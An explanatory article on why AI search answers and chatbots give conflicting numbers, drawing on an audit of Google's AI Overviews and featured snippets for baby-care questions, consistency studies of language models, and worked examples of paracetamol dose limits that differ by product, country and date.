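# Numeric Mismatches in AI-Generated Answers: Causes, Question Forms and Measurement

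## What is a numeric mismatch?

A numeric mismatch is a pair of answers to the same question that give different quantities, dates, durations, frequencies or likelihoods. Search engines and chatbots both produce them. For example, when Google was asked "when can babies start eating cereal?", a summary written by its language model gave a starting age of around 6 months. On the same page, a passage copied from a website listed infant cereals among the foods a child can eat by 7 or 8 months. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports this pair from an audit of baby care and pregnancy searches and labels it a numerical mismatch.

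Google's two answers differ by a month or two, but they can both be correct because they describe different stages. "Around 6 months" is when a baby can begin solid foods, while "by 7 or 8 months" is when the baby has moved on to a mixed diet. *When, What, and How to Introduce Solid Foods*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives both ages in consecutive sentences. It says that a child can begin solid foods at about 6 months, and by 7 or 8 months can eat foods from different groups, including infant cereals. The American Academy of Pediatrics describes the same course in *Starting Solid Foods*, which says that within a few months of the first solids, the daily diet should include a variety of foods, including cereal. Hu and colleagues do not name the website behind the copied passage, but its wording closely matches the CDC page. The passage as they print it lacks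 the earlier sentence, which gives the age that answers the question.

### Difference, contradiction and error

The cereal answers differ because they give different numbers (6, 7 and 8), but they do not necessarily contradict each other. Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same thing under the same conditions. For example, "Babies can start cereal at 6 months" and "no baby should have cereal before 8 months" would contradict each other. An error is a mismatch between a single answer and the facts, and establishing one requires outside evidence.

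If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which. If they differ without contradicting each other, both may be right. Two answers can also give the same wrong number.

Hu and colleagues use the term more loosely. They treat numeric mismatches as one type of contradiction, and define them as specific ranges, times, measurements or likelihoods that do not overlap and can create confusion. That suits a study of what parents see, because confusion does harm whether or not either answer is false, but a count based on this definition is not a count of wrong answers. In another of their examples, baby acne lasts "a few weeks or months" according to one answer and a few days to a couple of weeks according to the other. Babies vary, so both ranges could describe real cases. But the first answer would reassure a parent whose baby is in the fourth week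 of acne, and the second would worry them.

An accurate number can also be a bad answer if the question has a false premise. Google has given the example of the search "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", which returned the correct date of Lincoln's assassination. The company said it had since trained its systems to detect such premises, and that an update had made copied passages appear 40% less often in these cases.

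### How Google and chatbots produce an answer

The copied passage in the cereal example is a featured snippet, which is text that Google takes from one web page and shows as a direct answer. Any number in the snippet therefore appeared on that page first. Google shows a snippet when its automated systems determine that a passage on a relevant page can answer the question. Because the text is usually verbatim, it tends to stay the same from one search to the next.

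The summary in the example is an AI Overview. A version of Google's Gemini language model writes it from several web pages, and Google shows it on the results page. A language model is a system trained on text that produces an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from a probability distribution over the possible continuations. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found a median of eight cited pages per overview in March and April 2026. The model generates the wording for each search, and it often differs even when two people type the same query.

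A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini also runs on a language model, but it can answer without looking anything up. The number then comes from patterns the model learned from its training text, which may be out of date, and the reader has no page to check. Many chatbots can search the web first, and then they work much like an AI Overview.

Retrieval means finding pages or passages before copying or writing an answer. Google says that for AI Overviews, its search system fetches relevant, current pages for the model to work from. The model also generates related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Retrieval gives the model newer information than its training text and gives the reader links to follow. It also adds another way for two answers to differ, because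 each may be based on different pages, some of them written for a slightly different question.

A model that retrieves web pages can still add information the pages don't contain. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reported on early search tools that worked this way. The researcher Liu was concerned that nobody could easily tell which parts of a response came from the search results and which came from the model. Google warns on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to check important information in more than one place.

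### Four comparisons

The cereal pair comes from a comparison of two answers on one results page. Both respond to the same search, so wording, time and location cannot explain a difference. Researchers can compare the full texts or only the highlighted answers, which Google emphasises as the direct reply and which a hurried reader may read alone. This design captures conflicts that a real user could see. It cannot show which answer is wrong, and it leaves out every question for which Google displays only one of the two. Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, reported in August that longer overviews were pushing the ordinary results further down, so users may now have to scroll between two answers that once appeared together.

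Researchers can also put one question to two systems. Grossman, Liu and colleagues, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. They collected the ordinary results, the AI Overviews, and the answers of the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search switched on. For the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources, they measured how far the sources overlapped, using Jaccard similarity:

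*J = pages that appear in both lists ÷ distinct pages in the two lists together*

Two lists of nine pages with three pages in common have a similarity of 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. The averages were lower, at 0.18 between overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between overviews and Gemini, although Google makes all three. This comparison shows how much the sources vary by product, but it does not isolate the cause, because the systems differ in their pages, models and settings at once. Low overlap in sources does not prove that the numbers differ, since two websites can carry the same figure.

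Some of the gap between two systems might be chance. Grossman and colleagues checked this by running 100 queries twice on the same system, with device and location held constant. The similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. All three figures are well above 0.18, so chance alone does not account for the gap between systems. Cosmetic edits to the question, such as turning "what is" into "what's", also reduced the overlap in overview sources from 0.69 to 0.49 on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. The text of the overviews tended to change along with the sources (a correlation of 0.62).

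Asking a question repeatedly measures consistency, which is how often a system gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct. A chatbot that gave 9 months for cereal every time would get a perfect consistency score.

The remaining comparison is between an answer and the page it cites. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and used a language model to check each claim against the text of the cited pages. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims. For another 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other, and for 7.0%, the model found no support in any of them. These figures cover all kinds of claims, not only numeric ones. Unlike the other three comparisons, this one can show where an answer departed from its source.

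Its results need some care, however. Weather pages update constantly, and the crawler often fetched them hours or days after Google wrote the overview. By then the temperatures had changed, so the checker marked correct answers as unsupported. The researchers also left out social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the share of claims with a problem would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

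A faithful summary of a false page also passes this test. Grossman and colleagues describe an overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua before it had taken place. One of the several sources the overview cited, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed that Paul had won.

### Why agreement does not show that a number is right

Two matching numbers are good evidence if the answers were reached independently, but often they were not. An AI Overview and a featured snippet may draw on the same page, and two language models may have been trained on much the same text. Agreement between one model's repeated answers is even weaker evidence, because they all come from the same training.

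Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how far a model's answer can be trusted when the model repeats it. Participants in a graduate computer science course asked a model each test question 50 times and recorded how many replies matched the most common answer. One test, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When OpenAI's gpt-4.1 (2025) gave the same answer in at least 80% of its replies, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini gave its most common answer less often, in 82% of replies on average against 89% for gpt-4.1, but that answer was right slightly more often.

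Different models can also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one collection of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. In that test, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

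Answers that a model repeated more often were still somewhat more likely to be right in every combination of model and test that Ding examined, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. For each of the six model set-ups, the link was stronger on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on the four-option science test. A plausible reason is that wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only three to choose from than when there are 999. If so, a repeated date or dose is better evidence than a repeated letter on a multiple-choice test. It is still weak evidence, because a model may repeat a false figure that appears on many websites, even when there are a thousand possible answers.

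### Units and conditions

Two numbers can be called different only if they measure the same thing. Differences in units are often easy to resolve, since 500 milligrams is 0.5 grams and 26 weeks is about 6 months. Some conversions need another fact. For example, one answer might give a dose of syrup as 5 millilitres and another as 250 milligrams. The doses are equal if 5 millilitres of the syrup contains 250 milligrams of the drug, but if it contains 125 milligrams, the second dose is twice the first.

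The strength of the syrup is a condition, something the correct number depends on. Age, weight, country and date are others. A condition can change the number even within one topic. On its page about solid foods, the CDC lists yogurt and cheese among the foods a child can eat by 7 or 8 months, but does not recommend drinking cow's milk until the child is older than 12 months. An answer about when babies can have dairy could take either number from that page, and each would be correct for a different product. Software that compares quantities therefore needs rules for conditions as well as for units.

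Dates depend on conditions more often than they appear to. Xu and colleagues describe an overview that dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024. One of its sources gave 2023 and another gave 2024, so the checker recorded a conflict. A film can open in cinemas one year and reach a streaming service the next, so both dates may be right if each is labelled with its event. Another overview gave around 10:30 p.m. as the end time of the 2026 Oscars. The only cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony, but the checker passed the claim as vaguely supported because a different page put the usual length at three and a half hours. The time may have been a fair estimate for 2026, but readers could not have known from the overview that the source gave it for the previous year.

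## Which questions most often get different numbers?

Questions that begin with "when" get different numbers most often, followed by questions that begin with "how" and an adjective or adverb, such as "how long" or "how much". The evidence for this ranking is the audit by Hu and colleagues that supplied the baby cereal example. In April 2025, they searched Google for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, and compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet wherever both appeared on the same results page. They published the audit in May 2026 at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media.

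### How the audit chose its questions

The questions came from ORCAS, a public collection of 10.4 million distinct Bing searches. Hu and colleagues kept searches of at least three words that contained "baby", "babies", "pregnant" or "pregnancy", and dropped near-duplicates, which left 15,500. They then used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to remove searches about animals, celebrities and things like baby carrots. The model's decisions matched the researchers' own on all 50 searches they labelled by hand. Of the remaining 9,516 searches, 1,850 began with a question word, and the researchers sorted these into six question forms.

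| Question form | Typical openings | Questions available | Questions sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "is", "can", "should" | 526 | 200 |
| "How" + adjective or adverb | "how long", "how much", "how often" | 462 | 200 |
| "When" | "when" | 308 | 186 |
| "How to" | "how to" | 265 | 200 |
| Other "wh" words | "what", "who", "where", "which" | 238 | 200 |
| "Why" | "why" | 51 | 51 |

The sample has 1,037 questions. The researchers wrote the other 471 by wording 157 yes/no questions three ways each, to test whether a positive or negative tone changes the answer. For example, "Can infants have juice?" became "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?"

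This sampling makes the forms easier to compare, but it also affects the overall mismatch rate. "When" questions and questions with "how" plus an adjective or adverb make up 42% of the available questions but only 26% of those the researchers sent to Google. If these two forms produce the most numeric mismatches, the original mix of questions would have given a higher overall rate.

An automated browser ran the searches from a New York IP address on April 8 and 9, 2025. It was not logged in to a Google account, so personal history could not affect the results. Location within the United States probably made little difference either. In September 2024, the researchers ran 528 other questions as if from five American cities and found no significant difference in how often overviews and snippets appeared or in what they contained.

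Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of the 1,508 questions and a featured snippet for 32.5%. The comparison uses the 322 pages that showed both.

### What counted as a mismatch

Three people labelled the pairs using a codebook, a set of written labelling rules. A pair was consistent if the two answers gave similar information or if one only added detail to the other. Inconsistent pairs received one of three labels. In a binary (yes/no) contradiction, the answers exclude each other, as with "safe" and "unsafe". In a numeric mismatch, the answers give specific figures that do not overlap. The third label, "other problematic mismatches", covers answers that address different aspects of the question, disagree on how severe a risk is, or set different preconditions, such as a minimum age.

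The boundary between the last two labels is not sharp. For the question "can baby sleep with pacifier?", Google's overview said that this is generally safe, while the snippet said that breastfed infants should wait until they are at least 3 to 4 weeks old. The coders labelled the pair as an "other" mismatch, though a parent might well see a disagreement about age. The numeric category therefore misses some disagreements in which only one answer gives a number. It is broad in another respect, because its definition includes "any numerical or temporal or likelihood differences or mismatches", so two ranges that partly overlap could also count.

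To check that the labels did not depend on who assigned them, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between coders:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coders reached 0.74 on 100 samples, so they disagreed about a quarter as much as they would have by chance. Hu and colleagues call this moderate. That figure covers all the consistency labels together, and agreement on numeric mismatches alone could be higher or lower. Agreement on whether an answer was relevant was much higher, at 0.98. The coders discussed their disagreements before labelling the remaining pairs. They judged each pair twice, once on the whole answers and once on the highlighted answers alone.

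### Results for the 322 pages

| Label and question form | Whole answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric mismatch, all forms | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Yes/no contradiction, all forms | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Other mismatch, all forms | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Numeric mismatch, "when" | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| Numeric mismatch, "how" + adjective or adverb | 34.2% | 48.7% |
| Other mismatch, yes/no | 13.9% | 27.8% |
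| Other mismatch, "how to" | 17.8% | 25.0% |
| Other mismatch, "why" | 20.0% | 40.0% |

About a third of the whole-answer pairs were inconsistent in some way, and numeric mismatches were ten times as common as yes/no contradictions. That ratio is a little misleading because only yes/no questions produced yes/no contradictions. Of the answer pairs for those questions, 11.1% contradicted each other. A "when" question was about five times as likely to produce a numeric mismatch as a yes/no question was to produce a contradiction.

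The differences between forms are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but some of the percentages are based on few pages. Google showed snippets for 35.5% of the "when" questions (66 pages), so there are at most 66 "when" pairs. "Why" questions had only eight snippets. The 20% and 40% in the table may come from one or two pairs.

These figures don't show which answer was wrong. In a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google said overviews were "on par" with featured snippets in accuracy. The audit is compatible with this, since two features can be equally accurate on average and still give different numbers for many of the same questions.

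### Why "when" and "how long" questions lead

Hu and colleagues measured how often each question form produced a mismatch but did not test the causes, so the explanations below are inferences, some better supported than others.

The simplest explanation is that these questions ask for a quantity. Nearly every answer to "how long does it last?" contains a number, and many numbers are possible. A yes/no question has two main answers, so two systems that draw on different pages will still often give the same one. The codebook adds to this difference because a yes/no contradiction requires two answers that cannot both be true, while two different ranges can count as a numeric mismatch even when each describes some babies correctly. Part of the ranking therefore follows from the definition and would probably appear in any audit that used the same rules.

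Quantity questions also tend to leave out a condition, as the cereal question leaves out the stage of feeding. Even professional question writers find such gaps hard to avoid. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes the making of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that should each have a single, indisputable answer. Its makers used ChatGPT to flag questions with missing units or several possible answers, and kept a question only if two people agreed on the answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and from the results the makers estimated that about 3% of the test was still faulty.

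The examples they give of the remaining faults all concern distances or dates. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another had two correct answers, because an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015. For a third, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Nobody screens the questions that parents type into Google, so the share that leaves out a necessary condition is probably well above 3%.

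The right number can depend on the country, which people rarely type in their searches. In the audit, the most common source of health snippets was the website of England's National Health Service, nhs.uk. Together with its Scottish equivalent, NHS inform, it supplied about 13% of all the snippets, although every search came from New York. Where British and American advice differ, an overview based on American pages and a snippet from a British page could each be right for readers in that country.

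A later study suggests that AI Overviews handle missing conditions poorly. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote the grading criteria for each question. A language model graded the overviews against those criteria. Overviews earned 26.7% of the available points for accuracy and completeness on a group that included incomplete questions and questions that depend on local guidelines, compared with 52.4% on the highest-risk group, which included emergencies. The comparison is rough, because the low-scoring group also contained requests for medical paperwork. But across all questions, 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content rather than false statements. An answer that gives a number without its condition would also be missing content.

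Highlighting may add to the problem. A short highlight has little room for a range, an exception or the words "in most babies". For both of the leading forms, numeric mismatches were more common between highlighted answers than between whole answers. For "how" plus adjective or adverb, the share was 14.5 percentage points higher. Hu and colleagues give a non-numeric example of how much a highlight can lose. When asked about eating brie in pregnancy, Google highlighted a description of soft cheeses with a white coating but left out the words "should avoid" just before it.

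Highlighting had the opposite effect on the reworded yes/no questions. Numeric mismatches fell from 8.8% of whole-answer pairs to 4.6% of highlighted pairs for negative wordings, and from 9.1% to zero for neutral ones. This is probably because the highlight on a yes/no answer contains the verdict but not the numbers in the surrounding text. If so, highlighting makes a numeric disagreement clearer when the number is the answer but hides it when the number is a detail. The two columns of the table cover slightly different pages, because 12% of snippets and 7.5% of overviews had no highlight to compare.

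### Quantity questions that begin with other words

The audit sorts questions into six forms by how they begin, which is only a rough guide to whether they ask for a number. "What age can babies have water?" and "when can babies have water?" ask for the same thing, but the audit groups the first with "who" and "where" questions. Questions about medicine are especially easy to misplace. A parent might ask "how much paracetamol can a baby have?", "what is the right dose of paracetamol for a baby?" or "how to bring down a baby's fever". A good answer to any of these may contain a dose, but the audit would have put them in three different forms. So even though few numeric mismatches were visible outside the two leading forms, that is no reason to trust a dose in a "what" or "how to" answer.

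eMarketer's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, gives the example of the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Google's overview did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, all of which can affect the range. The search is a "what" question about a quantity, and it leaves out those conditions. Google has since turned off overviews for questions about liver tests.

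Researchers who sorted by subject instead of by opening word found a partly similar pattern, although they counted errors rather than mismatches. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real conversations with 25 language models for hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up or gets wrong. It found them in 40.8% of the conversations. The rate was highest, at 60%, in conversations about maths and number problems and in those about dates, times and calendars. Maths problems require calculation, however, so the error rate on them is weak evidence of whether a model can report the right age or dose.

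In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 cases in which a system's answer departed from European heart guidelines. The largest category was errors in numeric thresholds, with 25 cases (42.4%), while invented attributions accounted for 10.2%. However, guidelines contain many thresholds, so we can't tell whether numbers were more prone to error than words without knowing how many of the correct statements were also numeric. Automatic checks had raised 606 flags, of which 87 were differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

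Error rates may differ between dates and other quantities. *FactNet* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on questions built from a large database of facts. The sample contained equal numbers of facts about times, quantities, places and relations between things. On the English questions, GPT-4o made more errors about times and relations than about quantities or places. Unlike an AI Overview, it had no web pages to consult. The result fits the audit's finding that "when" questions come first, but it does not support the broader idea that language models are error-prone with every kind of number.

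### Hidden overviews, tone and sources

Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that Google had generated and included in the code of the results page but hidden from the user. Some of these pages carried a notice that no overview was available, and others showed nothing in its place. Where a page also had a snippet, only 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Bruns (2025), in *Auditing the Quality of Google's AI Overviews and Feature Snippets*, notes from a conference talk on the audit, gives the same result as a contradiction rate of 70%. About 16% of the hidden overviews also failed to address the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones.

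Google's filter therefore seems to remove many of the worse answers, so the visible mismatches understate how often the model's text differs from the snippet. However, Google may not be checking for conflicting numbers. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, and Google may have withheld them for that reason alone.

The evidence that tone matters is weak. Positive wordings produced no numeric mismatches, while neutral and negative wordings produced them in about 9% of whole-answer pairs. But the differences in consistency between the three wordings across all labels were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). Tone had a clearer effect on whether Google displayed a snippet, which it did for 48.4% of the negative questions and 24.8% of the neutral ones. A parent who asks whether something is "unsafe" is therefore more likely to see two answers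 to compare.

"When" questions also drew more on business and shopping sites, and less on health sites, than any other question form. Business and shopping sites made up between 10.8% and 22.7% of their sources, and health sites between 45.5% and 63.1%. For "why" questions, the business and shopping share was at most 1.5%. A company that sells nappies or baby food might give ages that suit its products, which could contribute to the mismatches, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether pairs with a commercial source disagreed more often.

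The business and shopping category is also less commercial than it sounds. The researchers took their labels from FortiGuard, a web-filtering service, which classes NHS inform as a business. That public health site accounts for about 15 of the 59 snippets from business and shopping sites across all questions. Without it, the share of such snippets falls from 12% to 9%, against about 7% for ordinary search results counted the same way. The list of websites covers all question forms together, so the effect on "when" questions alone is unknown.

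### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

The audit covers one topic, one country, one language, one search engine and two days. Of these limits, the topic probably matters most. Babies change quickly and at different speeds, so the answer to a "when" question about them is often a range. "When did the Titanic sink?" has a single date, which any two competent systems should give, so "when" questions about history may produce far fewer mismatches. Questions about recovery times or the shelf life of food may produce about as many as questions about babies. The audit also left out searches that do not begin with a question word, which made up four-fifths of the relevant searches in ORCAS.

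Larger audits have followed, but none counts numeric mismatches by question form. Agnoli and colleagues collected their overviews in September 2026, almost a year and a half after Hu and colleagues, and compared them with physicians' criteria and with the cited pages. Some of the errors they describe involve time. For one drug that can become toxic within days, for example, the physicians' criteria penalised advice to check blood levels every two weeks. Where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one such claim. The researchers did not separate claims with numbers from the rest, and their questions had a median length of 31 words, much longer than a typical search.

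Xu and colleagues sorted questions by opening word, but only to see how often Google showed an overview. In their sample of trending searches from spring 2026, Google showed one for 84.3% of questions beginning with "how" and 72.6% of those beginning with "when", compared with 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did". Google therefore often shows an AI-written answer for the question forms that ranked highest for mismatches. Phrasing a search as a question also makes an overview more likely. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 86.2% of a set of natural questions, and for 76.5% when they reduced the same questions to keywords.

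The original comparison may be getting harder to repeat. In *Goodbye, Featured Snippets*, an analysis for the search marketing company Ahrefs, Law reports that snippets declined as AI Overviews spread, and suggests that overviews have replaced them. With fewer pages showing both, a new audit would need many more searches to collect 322 pairs, or would have to compare the overview with something else, such as the top ordinary result or a chatbot's answer.

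## Why do sources give different numbers in the first place?

Web pages give different numbers for the same question for four main reasons: they assume different conditions, they date from different times, they reflect different sides of an unsettled debate, or one of them is wrong. A good answer depends on which reason applies. If one page is out of date, the reader needs only the newer number, but if two pages describe different medicines, the reader needs both numbers and the name of the medicine for each.

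*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and Bar-Ilan University, turns this idea into a classification. It sorts the search results for a question into five types and describes how an answer should treat each one.

| Type | How the sources relate | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | They agree, apart from wording or level of detail | State the answer directly, without hedging |
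| Complementary information | They give different answers that can all be true | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | They give incompatible answers to a subjective or unsettled question | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | They are incompatible because the correct answer has changed | Give the newest answer, and mention older ones only as older |
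| Misinformation | At least one is probably false or misleading | Ignore it and answer from reliable sources |

Sources can give different numbers without contradicting each other. For the question "When did the Titanic set sail?", one search result gives April 10, 1912 and another gives April 1912, which is the same date in less detail. A third result mentions April 11, but that is when the ship anchored off Ireland, so it doesn't answer the question.

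Cattan and colleagues separate complementary answers from incompatible ones by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all of them at once. For "When did Toyota first come?", the search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which looked contradictory. When the researchers read the full articles, they found that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of early cars.

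### Different conditions: the daily limit for paracetamol

Paracetamol, called acetaminophen in the United States, has at least three daily limits for adults there. Regular Strength Tylenol contains 325 mg per tablet, and its label allows up to 10 tablets in 24 hours, or 3,250 mg. Extra Strength Tylenol contains 500 mg per caplet, and its label sets a lower limit of 6 caplets in 24 hours, or 3,000 mg. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Acetaminophen* page gives a third limit of 4,000 mg for anyone aged 12 or over.

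All three are correct. The first two are the most an adult should take of one particular product unless a doctor directs otherwise. The third is a limit on the total from every medicine a person takes, as the FDA explains in its advice on cold and flu remedies, many of which also contain the drug. This general limit does not make it acceptable to take eight Extra Strength caplets, because the FDA also tells people never to exceed the label. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on dosing questions, applies the same rule that the general limit does not replace the lower product limits.

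Even with the right label, it is easy to pick the wrong figure. Both Tylenol labels also warn that severe liver damage may occur above 4,000 mg. A hurried reader, or a program looking for the highest daily amount, could mistake that figure for the recommended limit.

Multiplication can produce the same mistake. The dose of Extra Strength Tylenol is 2 caplets every 6 hours, which comes to 8 caplets (4,000 mg) a day, but the daily limit on the label is 6 caplets. For Regular Strength, 2 tablets every 4 hours comes to 12 tablets (3,900 mg) a day, but the limit is 10. An answer that gives the dose and the interval but omits the daily limit therefore implies a total above that limit.

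The maximum dose depends on the person as well as the product. A child aged 6 to 11 can have at most 5 Regular Strength tablets a day, or 1,625 mg. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* page advises that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose. According to the Government of Canada's *Acetaminophen* (2016), the safe maximum may also be lower for people with liver disease and people who have three or more alcoholic drinks every day.

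### Official advice that differs by country

In Canada, the daily limit for Extra Strength Tylenol is 8 tablets, or 4,000 mg. This is a third higher than the limit in the United States, although the tablets are the same strength. Tylenol's *Pain Relief Dosing Directions for Adults*, written for Canadian customers, warns that maximum daily doses differ between the two countries. The Government of Canada also gives 4,000 mg, which it equates with eight 500 mg tablets or twelve 325 mg tablets. The second equivalence is rounded, since twelve 325 mg tablets contain 3,900 mg.

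The sources also differ on how often and for how long people can take the drug. The table compares the current Tylenol label with the NHS page, last reviewed in March 2026.

| Advice for adults on 500 mg tablets | US (Extra Strength Tylenol) | England (NHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Single dose | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Time between doses | 6 hours | At least 4 hours |
| Most in 24 hours | 6 (3,000 mg) | 8 (4,000 mg) |
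| Longest use without a doctor's advice | 10 days | 3 days |

The British advice allows a larger daily amount but for fewer days. The American ten-day limit follows federal rules for nonprescription painkillers. A British page and an American page could therefore answer "how long can I take paracetamol for?" with numbers that differ by more than a factor of three, even though each correctly reports its own country's advice. An American may well see the British answer, since nhs.uk was a common source of snippets in the New York audit by Hu and colleagues. A doctor can override either limit, so neither number marks the day the drug becomes harmful.

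The US label also contains a three-day limit, but only for fever. Anyone whose fever lasts longer should stop taking the drug and ask a doctor. An American answer of "3 days" would match the British figure but refer to how long the fever lasts, not to use of the drug in general. Comparing only the numbers can therefore miss a difference in conditions or suggest a disagreement where there is none.

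### Numbers that change over time

The US limit for Extra Strength Tylenol used to be the same as Canada's. NEJM Clinician (2011), a news service for doctors, reported that Johnson & Johnson was reducing the daily maximum from eight pills to six to lower the risk of overdose. The new label was due that autumn. A web page from early 2011 that gave the limit as 4,000 mg was correct at the time but is now wrong for the American product.

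The change was voluntary, and other manufacturers did not have to follow. A page that gives 4,000 mg as the limit for 500 mg tablets may therefore be an old page about American Tylenol, a current page about another brand, or a page for Canadian or British readers. The reader can't tell which from the number alone, and the publication date would show only whether the page is old.

Running totals go out of date more predictably. For the question "How many people have been on the International Space Station?", Cattan and colleagues found pages that gave 244 as of September 2021, 258 as of May 2022 and 279 as of March 2024. They treated 279 as the answer and accepted the others as older figures. They marked down a response that presented 258 and "over 260" as a disagreement between sources.

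A date is another condition, since 244 would be the right answer to a question about September 2021. Outdated information still deserves its own category because people who ask how many astronauts have visited the station, or how much medicine they can take, almost always want the current figure. It is usually reasonable to assume this without asking, but it isn't safe to assume which medicine they have.

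### Disputed research

Experts can also look at the same risk and choose different numbers. *Population prevalence of high dose paracetamol in dispensed paracetamol/opioid prescription combinations* describes a 2009 meeting at which FDA advisory committees recommended cutting the maximum daily dose of paracetamol to 3.25 g. The FDA's general limit is still 4 g. The same article cites a Canadian guideline group that recommends no more than 3.2 g a day for people with chronic non-cancer pain.

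China's Center for Drug Evaluation recommends an even lower limit of 2 g a day for all adults, half the American maximum, according to Yin, Ma and colleagues (2022) in *Efficacy and safety of intravenous acetaminophen (2 g/day) for reducing opioid consumption*. They think the likely reasons are the risk of liver damage and the lower average body mass index of the Chinese population.

Their own trial tested whether 2 g a day is enough to be useful. Patients recovering from orthopaedic surgery received either 500 mg of paracetamol or a placebo by drip every 6 hours, and could give themselves morphine as needed. Over 24 hours, the 116 patients on paracetamol used an average of 8.7 mg of morphine, and the 119 on placebo used 11.2 mg. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers judged it too small to matter clinically, and pain scores did not differ significantly. The trial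 had no group on 4 g a day, so it cannot show whether the higher limit would have been worth the added risk.

Whether this counts as a dispute depends on who is asking. For a patient in Beijing, 2 g is the local advice and the American figure applies elsewhere. But for someone asking how much paracetamol an adult can safely take, the two regulators disagree. A good answer to that question would give both limits and name the regulator that set each.

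### Errors

Some numbers are wrong. When Cattan and colleagues searched for the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, one page gave May 30, 2017. The season began on April 4, 2017 and ended on May 30, so the page's author may have copied the date of the last episode instead of the first. A comment in the researchers' paper gives the correct answer as April 7, 2020, which also seems to be a mistake.

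Even a single source can contain conflicting numbers. In their discussion, Yin and colleagues put the reduction in morphine use at 32.6%, but the averages in their results imply about 22%. The higher figure may come from a different calculation or be a mistake. Two summaries of the paper could therefore report different reductions, depending on which section they drew from.

Sources can also contain errors alongside legitimate differences. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 500 questions whose sources mix several valid answers with planted errors and irrelevant passages. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor with the same name in 1956, while a doctored document gives 1998. A correct answer must give 1963 and 1956, explain whom each year belongs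 to, and leave out 1998. The best existing method tested matched the full set of correct answers on only 32.6% of questions. It used Llama 3.3, an open model that is now about two years old.

### How common is each type?

Cattan and colleagues also assembled a benchmark, CONFLICTS, from 458 search queries. They took the top ten Google results for questions from four existing collections, and added queries from a fifth collection that came with its own search results. After removing 18 queries with no relevant results, they had an average of 9.2 results per query. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each query separately, then discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the outcome.

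| Type | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 35% |
| Complementary information | 115 | 25% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | 25% |
| Outdated information | 62 | 14% |
| Misinformation | 5 | 1% |

These shares do not describe ordinary searches, as the researchers warn. They deliberately chose collections likely to produce conflicts. One contains questions about fast-changing facts, another contains controversial yes/no questions, and two contain questions whose answers depend on the date or place. The benchmark also covers all kinds of answers, so it does not measure how often numbers in particular disagree for each reason.

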